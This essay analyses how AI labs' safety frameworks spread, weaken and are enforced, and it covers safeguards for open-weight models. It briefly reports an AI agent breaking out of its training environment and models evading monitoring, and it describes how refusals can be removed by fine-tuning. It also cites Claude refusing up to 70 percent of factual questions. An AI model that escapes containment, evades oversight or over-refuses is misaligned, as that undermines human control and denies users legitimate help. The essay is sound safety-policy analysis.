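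Imported rules can become a ritual, as the sceptics say, but INPO's history suggests that this depends on who checks compliance as well as on the rules. INPO's inspectors knew the work, refused to use checklists and could put pressure on a company's chief executive. Responsible Care's members, by contrast, assessed themselves. Inspectors like INPO's also make Manheim's case for culture look more practical, because they give managers a reason to act carefully before everyone in the company believes in doing so. Shook made a similar argument about NUMMI, where new behaviour came before new beliefs.

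### Four predictions

If the comparison with factories, hospitals and these two industries is a good one, the spread of AI frameworks should follow certain patterns:

1. **Documents will become alike faster than conduct does.** The prediction fails if companies with similar frameworks also test their models with similar thoroughness and respond to bad results in similar ways.
2. **Measures that protect a company's own business will spread further than measures that cost it sales.** For a company that sells access to its models, security against theft should be more common in practice than delayed releases. The prediction fails if companies give up revenue for safety as readily as they protect their property.
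3. **Recipients will do more when experienced people join them and have power over releases.** The prediction fails if companies that work from published documents alone do just as well.
4. **Outside checks with consequences will matter more than the country a company comes from.** Companies that a regulator, insurer or major customer can inspect and penalize should follow their frameworks more closely than their neighbours do. The prediction fails if companies from one country behave much alike whether or not anyone can hold them to their rules.

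## From one American AI lab to another

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and wanted rivals to copy it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still lists "exportable" among the qualities such rules should have. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which developers would compete to be safer and lawmakers might later draw on their practices.

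In its post announcing version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's came out in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024, so the claim slightly understates how long Google DeepMind took. When METR first compared frameworks, in August 2024, it had three to compare.

By then governments had begun to press companies for safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives the same count for March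 2026. Companies with frameworks kept revising them, and Anthropic reached version 3.3 of its own in May 2026.

Most of the twelve appeared after the Seoul pledge, so imitation between rivals can't fully explain them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a less formal kind of pressure. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

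This is plausible, because labs compete hard for researchers. But Amodei has a stake in the story, and he calls the practice only "X". The pressure would work best for practices that job candidates can see from outside. A recruit who turns a company down gives it a reason to change but no help in changing, unlike Toyota's trainers, who brought their skills to NUMMI.

### What the twelve frameworks have in common

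METR's comparison shows which parts the companies wrote down.

| Element | Number of frameworks | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people use the model | 12 | – |
| Accountability, such as board or outside oversight | 12 | – |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 | – |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
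| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Eleven companies wrote that they would protect their weights from theft, and eight wrote that they would halt development under some conditions. This difference supports the idea that measures that protect a company's own business spread further than measures that reduce its sales. The support is weak, though, because a clause about halting doesn't reduce sales until the company has to use it.

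The rarest element on METR's list is the commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, which depends heavily on the testers' skill. This fits the argument that companies copy the visible part of a practice first. But METR started the list when it had only three frameworks to compare, so the count partly measures how closely later companies resemble the first ones. Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular fields of use, not only catastrophic ones, and may have left some elements out on purpose.

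Six companies' frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) contain all nine elements, but their clauses vary a good deal in strength, which a count doesn't measure. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the biological weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training. Meta's threshold covers models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. Read literally, Meta's wording might put a dangerous model below the threshold if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

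The policies also differ in how firmly they are worded. OpenAI writes that "we do not deploy" a model above its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR's table lists both companies as having capability thresholds, but METR also says that the policies differ substantially despite what they share.

### Grading what companies do

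The broadest comparison of companies' practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests of dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents, news reports and outside benchmarks, and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall score.

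| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** |
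| **Score out of 4.3** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** |

The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, so it is not a neutral observer. In 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The experts are well qualified, but the institute chose them and keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

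The institute acknowledges that its evidence also has limits. It relied mainly on what companies disclose and had to assume that official reports were true. It often couldn't tell whether a company was doing little about safety or just disclosing little. It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

Small differences in letter grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 short of a C+ on the usual American scale. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much harder to dismiss. One company scored four times as high as another, even though all five are American and had signed the Seoul commitments. An AI company's home country is therefore a poor predictor of its score on this index.

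The experts' recommendations are more useful than their grades for seeing who can stop a release. They recommend that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risks internally. At Google DeepMind, they couldn't tell which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. A safety team that can appeal only to the executive who wants the launch has less protection than the nurses in Michigan's hospital programme, who could call on the programme's leaders for support.

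Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff who suspect violations, and an annual outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. In its public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that an October 2024 review found several lapses in following its own rules. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

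Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush them. The reason is sensible, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the lapses. The admission makes its framework easier to assess, and it shows that even the company that wrote the first framework found the testing hard to do properly.

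### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta and xAI both received a D in the previous edition, in winter 2025. By the summer, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh.

Meta improved partly by writing more down. Its new framework gives more detail on how the company identifies risks and anticipates threats. Meta also pays outsiders who find certain flaws in its systems, and this scheme now covers catastrophic risks. But the experts found that Meta undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging the company. An employee deciding whether to report a bad test result is likely to learn more from that enforcement than from the policy.

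The experts' criticism of xAI was harsher. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no data on whether the company's models could automate AI research. They also found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Only months earlier, METR had credited xAI's framework with conditions for halting deployment. The company may have revised the framework in between, but a framework can evidently include such conditions without a procedure for acting on them.

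xAI's case also complicates some of the institute's own advice. The experts urge Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. METR had described xAI as one of the two companies that relied most heavily on quantitative benchmarks, and it got the worst grade of the five. A number makes a threshold clearer, but the company still has to run the right test and act on the result.

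xAI may have fallen partly because it didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began, while Meta did. A company that stops responding will lose marks even if nothing inside it has changed. The missing response can't easily explain the F for current harms, however, because that grade drew on outside benchmarks and reported incidents.

### Looking inside a rival

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that the other could test the models themselves. They published the results that August.

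Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most respects. OpenAI found that in some tests of factual accuracy, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models refused much less often but made more mistakes.

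Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, can transfer skill as well as rules, because each company sees how the other's testers work and what they look for. Their exercise was the closest the two labs had come to the practice of American nuclear companies, which inspect each other's plants. But the labs examined only models already on sale, not how the other company decided to sell them. Unlike a nuclear plant, neither lab faced a penalty for a bad result.

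Amodei has since committed Anthropic to closer inspection by outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with them, and he says a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. These evaluators could see much of what a published framework leaves out, such as how hard the testers tried and whether anyone overruled them.

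### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic describes version 2.2 of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe unless it has adequate safeguards. The original version was more explicit, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind.

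Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies in detail, and the main changes were these:

| | Before version 3 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause | No promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Start high, and may fall if rivals' are weaker | Start lower, and rise if rivals' do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
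| Protecting weights from hostile states | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it switched on in May 2025, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it will grade itself.

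Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the strongest safeguards may also be impossible for any single company. The research organization RAND has said that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped.

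The thresholds had also proved less useful than expected. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and a more powerful model is available by the time such a trial ends.

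That reason is the most persuasive, because even a company with no competitors would face the problem. The problem also made the old policy awkward to apply honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to decide that the model hadn't. Managers who promise not to punish workers for stopping the line face a similar temptation when the plant falls behind schedule.

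Anthropic's argument about competition is harder to judge because the company never tested it. It says the burden of introducing its existing safeguards was reasonable, and it gave up the pause before reaching the levels where it expected that burden to become unbearable.

### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

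In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the new policy, whose development he led. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its rules, but he accepts that people easily got the impression that it had made a binding promise, and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the piece says that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on what other companies did, and had said only that the company would revise the policy as it learned more.

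This resembles the misunderstanding over bonuses at Credit Suisse. Someone who read the main text and someone who read the footnote could understand Anthropic's promise differently, and both think they had understood it correctly. The critics have the better case about how most people would have read it, but the footnote shows that the formal change in 2026 was smaller than the headlines implied.

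Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they think an honest statement of its limits is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still object that the company sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, with outside review of its Risk Reports required only in narrow circumstances. In April, Anthropic partly addressed this by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

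### Does retreat spread too?

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some cited what competitors might do.

The dates don't fully support the conclusion that the retreat spread from Anthropic as the frameworks had. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3, OpenAI wrote into its framework that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could have taken the idea from Anthropic's 2024 footnote, or both companies could have been responding independently to the same competition.

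Whatever the reason a lab drops a safety commitment, other labs should find that easier to copy than a safeguard. Copying a biological test requires people who can run it and managers who will act on the result, but a lab can drop a commitment by deleting a sentence from its policy. It may also face less criticism if the leading lab has already drawn it.

Promises that depend on competitors can undermine each other. Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their word without ever pausing. The institute found this pattern in the companies' 2026 statements in favour of slowing down. Every statement required several well-funded companies in several countries to stop together on terms they could all verify, and no company offered to go first.

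Conditions can also raise standards. Version 3 commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if strong evidence shows that it works better and the cost is comparable. This would help spread low-cost improvements. A long pause is expensive, so the commitment does little for the practice that Anthropic gave up.

The companies' actions later in 2026 were more encouraging than their earlier writing. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent broke out of the closed environment where it was being trained. Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the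 delay and that six weeks is substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Nine months after deleting its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed training. Keeping up a practice when no rule requires it is close to what Kostova and Roth mean by internalization. But Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing new laws, and he presented the company's actions as a demonstration of its belief in those laws, so the delay also had a political use. Both pauses are known mainly from the companies' own accounts. They count against the prediction that companies won't give up revenue for safety, but only modestly, because there were just two, both were short, and one followed a frightening incident.

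### California's law

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and made part of this voluntary system mandatory. Large developers must now publish a framework and follow it. The law counts a developer as large if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

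These duties make it riskier to publish a framework and ignore it. But each company still writes its own thresholds, and it may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore avoid punishment for breaking a promise to pause by withdrawing the promise first.

A duty to comply also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, alongside the voluntary policy that holds its more ambitious goals. This separation lets the company state those goals without risking a penalty if it misses them. Anyone who wants to know what Anthropic must do has to read the compliance framework rather than the better-known voluntary policy.

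As far as outsiders can see, other companies have also responded mostly by publishing documents. As American and European deadlines approached, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its experts found that some of these documents still lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. xAI's grade fell during the law's first five months. Five months is too soon to judge the law, but the lower grade fits the prediction that documents improve faster than conduct.

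### An argument over shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt shared limits on how capable their models may become. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*.

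Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Suppose a text has *N* words, and the model gives the word that actually comes next in each place a probability of *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* words, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If the model always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

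OpenAI published its own figures going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood but thought shared standards were urgent enough to justify it. Anthropic responded on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Within about two weeks, both labs had released figures that companies rarely reveal, though no law required it.

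Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also listed three weaknesses of using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

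His second objection is that a lab could stay within the limit by adjusting its training to make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

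These are good objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki hadn't proposed that. By Kaplan's own account, the limits would rest on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan suggests these might be a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies' views on what to measure are closer than the objections make them seem.

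The proposal also has larger gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had similar gaps in the 1990s.

Even honest labs would need to agree on how to measure. Perplexity depends on the text the model has to predict, so two labs using different texts could report different figures for equally good models. English hospitals had similar trouble comparing infection rates.

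## Developers that release their model weights

According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds in June 2026, within days of its public release. Such an order can work because Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have shut down its own service, but everyone who had downloaded a copy would still have it.

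Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first three frameworks, and all three ran their strongest models on their own servers. If a developer that releases its weights copies their rules but doesn't follow one, that may be because nobody there cares about the rule or because the rule can't work for an open model.

### Which parts still work

The nine elements that METR found in frameworks depend on different things, and open release affects each of them differently.

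| Element | What it depends on | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A judgement about what the model can do | Still work, but must allow for what others could turn the model into |
| Drawing out full capabilities in tests | Skilled testers with enough time | Still works before release, but is harder |
| Timing of tests | The power to act on a late result | Later tests can warn people but can't change their copies |
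| Protection of weights | Secrecy | Useless for the released version |
| Safeguards on use | Running the model on the developer's servers | Filters, monitoring and account bans cover only the developer's own service |
| Conditions for halting deployment | The power to hold a model back or withdraw it | Work only before release |
| Conditions for halting development | Control over further training | Cover the developer's next model, while others can keep training this one |
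| Accountability | Reviewers with access and authority | Still works for the decision to release |
| Updating the framework | The power to apply new rules | New rules cover only future models |

Security still matters for versions the developer keeps private. These may include a model from before the developer added safeguards, or one that its testers deliberately made more dangerous. A thief who took one of these would have something the developer meant to leave out of the public release.

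Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it, but further training can remove it. The same is true of most other safeguards that developers add at the end of training.

A missed danger does more harm in an open release because the developer can't take the model back. Suppose a company's tests overlook a dangerous ability and the mistake comes to light after a month. The company can then fix or withdraw a hosted model, but an open-weight model might stay useful to attackers for two years. If the expected harm per month is the same, the open release does 24 times as much harm, and the developer would need tests that miss such abilities only one twenty-fourth as often to bring the risk down to that of the hosted model. These figures are invented, and defences may improve during the two years,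 but a threshold that is cautious enough for a hosted model may be too lax for an open one.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If a developer can't control what people ask a model, it can try to keep the model from learning the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the best-documented test of this idea. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design, but some were trained on filtered text and others on the full collection.

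The filter first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list associated with biological threats. In the strict version, the researchers removed all of these, or 8 to 9 percent of the documents. In a looser version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents used in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

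The researchers measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question had four options, so random guessing should have scored 25 percent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

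The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Retraining for harmless purposes, which companies do all the time, quickly weakened the main rival safeguard but did not affect the filtered models. This matters because a business adapting an open model could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

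O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering has limits. An attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand, so they think the real obstacle is getting good training text. The documents and questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Filtered models could also use dangerous information if a user or a search tool supplied it, although a user who already has the information needs less help from the model. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

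Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to recognize such behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of the documents.

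In a later experiment, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further than filtering by actively suppressing some knowledge while the model learned everything else. It used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To restore that knowledge in billion-parameter models, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The trade-off between suppressing medical knowledge and preserving other knowledge improved as models grew, but even the largest models tested were far smaller than the ones people worry about.

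*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier labs already filter training data in some form as part of their safety work. It adds that discarding whole documents also removes useful text, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents.

### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. A normal safety test would have measured how often the models refused dangerous requests, but that measurement is of little use for judging a model that anyone can retrain.

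The team imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch. It gave this attacker OpenAI's best training methods. It found that the attacker could remove almost all of the model's refusals with little loss of ability, so it did not count refusals as protection and focused on what the model could do without them.

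According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company retrained gpt-oss-120b to test whether an attacker could bring it up to OpenAI's High threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The retrained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1. In hacking it scored below o3, and no model could break through the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released the original.

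OpenAI adapted the framework substantially. It kept its threshold and its review group, but tested the most dangerous version of the model it could make instead of the version it planned to release. In the terms used for factories abroad, the new test is a partial functional equivalent for the monitoring that an open release rules out. It is only partial because monitoring can catch a danger that nobody predicted.

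Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the danger because their training sets were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. However, they did not retrain the rival open models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. A worst-case test can also show only what was possible when the developer ran it, because an attacker in 2027 can apply that year's methods to weights from 2025.

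The tests also gave a disappointing result for data filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. It had not halved that text for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two models did about equally well on biology. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance* because the comparisons and the filtering were different. EleutherAI compared models that differed only in their filtering, and it preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. OpenAI compared two different models and kept about half of the text from those biology collections. Without more detail, the phrase "filters its training data" in a developer's framework could describe either approach.

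A worst-case test is also expensive to copy. OpenAI had the training methods, biologists and computers because it was already a leading closed developer. Szulanski's finding about absorptive capacity applies here, because a smaller company could read all of OpenAI's account, agree with it, and still be unable to repeat the test.

### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A developer can also offer a model on its own servers first and look for problems before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. Moonshot, a Beijing company, did this with its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3. British and American government testers published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights.

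The main test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, another open model, scored 24 percent. But on 41 tasks involving a part of the Chrome browser, K3 never took full control, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20 tasks. The testers could run only some of their usual evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Early access is therefore more useful if the developer plans it with outside testers in mind.

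The most cautious option is to release a weaker model and keep the strongest one closed, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss and kept o3 closed. This delays open access to the strongest capabilities, but by less than it used to. Import AI (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that recent open models match the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

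A few months before an equally capable open model arrives can still be valuable. Anthropic's closed Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Software makers can use that time to fix flaws like these, provided they hear about them and users install the fixes.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI combined staged release with data filtering for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more reinforcement learning. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced in October 2026 that the model was available on the company's own services and that the full weights would follow by 4 November.

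According to the summary of the launch post in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot also noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training grew, though the company had not set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

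Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, and allowed three attempts to produce a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other open models on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
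|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor (90.5 − 33.3). The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the gain. The same 9.5-point drop doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The fraction of the gain removed is more relevant to safety, because someone choosing between K3 and K3.1 Pro as a hacking tool would still find K3.1 Pro far better.

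The result was weaker than EleutherAI's because facts about dangerous viruses appear in a limited number of documents, while much of hacking is ordinary programming skill applied to a different purpose. A model that reads and writes code well will therefore have some hacking ability even without training on security material. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming skill and largely did. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. The hacking tests measured only the model as Moonshot trained it, not how much of the missing ability a user could restore with further training.

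Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since a company that cared only about appearances could have announced the filtering and left out the numbers. Few developers, open or closed, report how much a safeguard changed, and this comparison is informative because it shows how small the filtering's effect was.

K3 may also have inherited a safeguard by accident. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking. If the accusation is true, a closed company's filters limited an open model it had no control over. K3.1 Pro's scores suggest any such effect didn't last.

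### Meta's threshold

Meta is the best-known Western company to have released powerful open-weight models. Its framework requires it to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic plan if Meta can't reduce the risk. Lower thresholds depend on how much the model would help an attacker. In one of Meta's scenarios, a small group with little or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complicated laboratory work.

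The condition about reducing the risk affects open models differently. A closed developer can respond to a dangerous ability with filters, monitoring and identity checks. If Meta plans to publish the weights, few such measures remain, so the same ability should more often lead Meta to stop or to keep the model closed. Read this way, the rule suits open release well because it lets the form of release depend on what Meta can still control.

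The word "uniquely" in Meta's threshold makes it depend on what rivals have released. Outsiders also wouldn't easily know how Meta had applied it. By the summer of 2026, Meta had added provisions on losing control of a model but weakened its pledge to pause. The experts consulted by the Future of Life Institute still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit them. Unaudited judgements are riskier when a company releases weights, because it can't reverse the release.

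### Does one more open model matter?

The usual defence of an open release is that it adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already exists. If attackers can download an equally capable model today, withholding another one protects hardly anyone. Open release also has benefits. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). Outside researchers can examine and retrain an open model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. EleutherAI published its filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study what the filtering changed.

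OpenAI relied partly on this defence for gpt-oss. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say they gave such comparisons more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could not meaningfully intervene after release. That inability to intervene seems at least as good a reason to set a stricter limit on the model's total danger.

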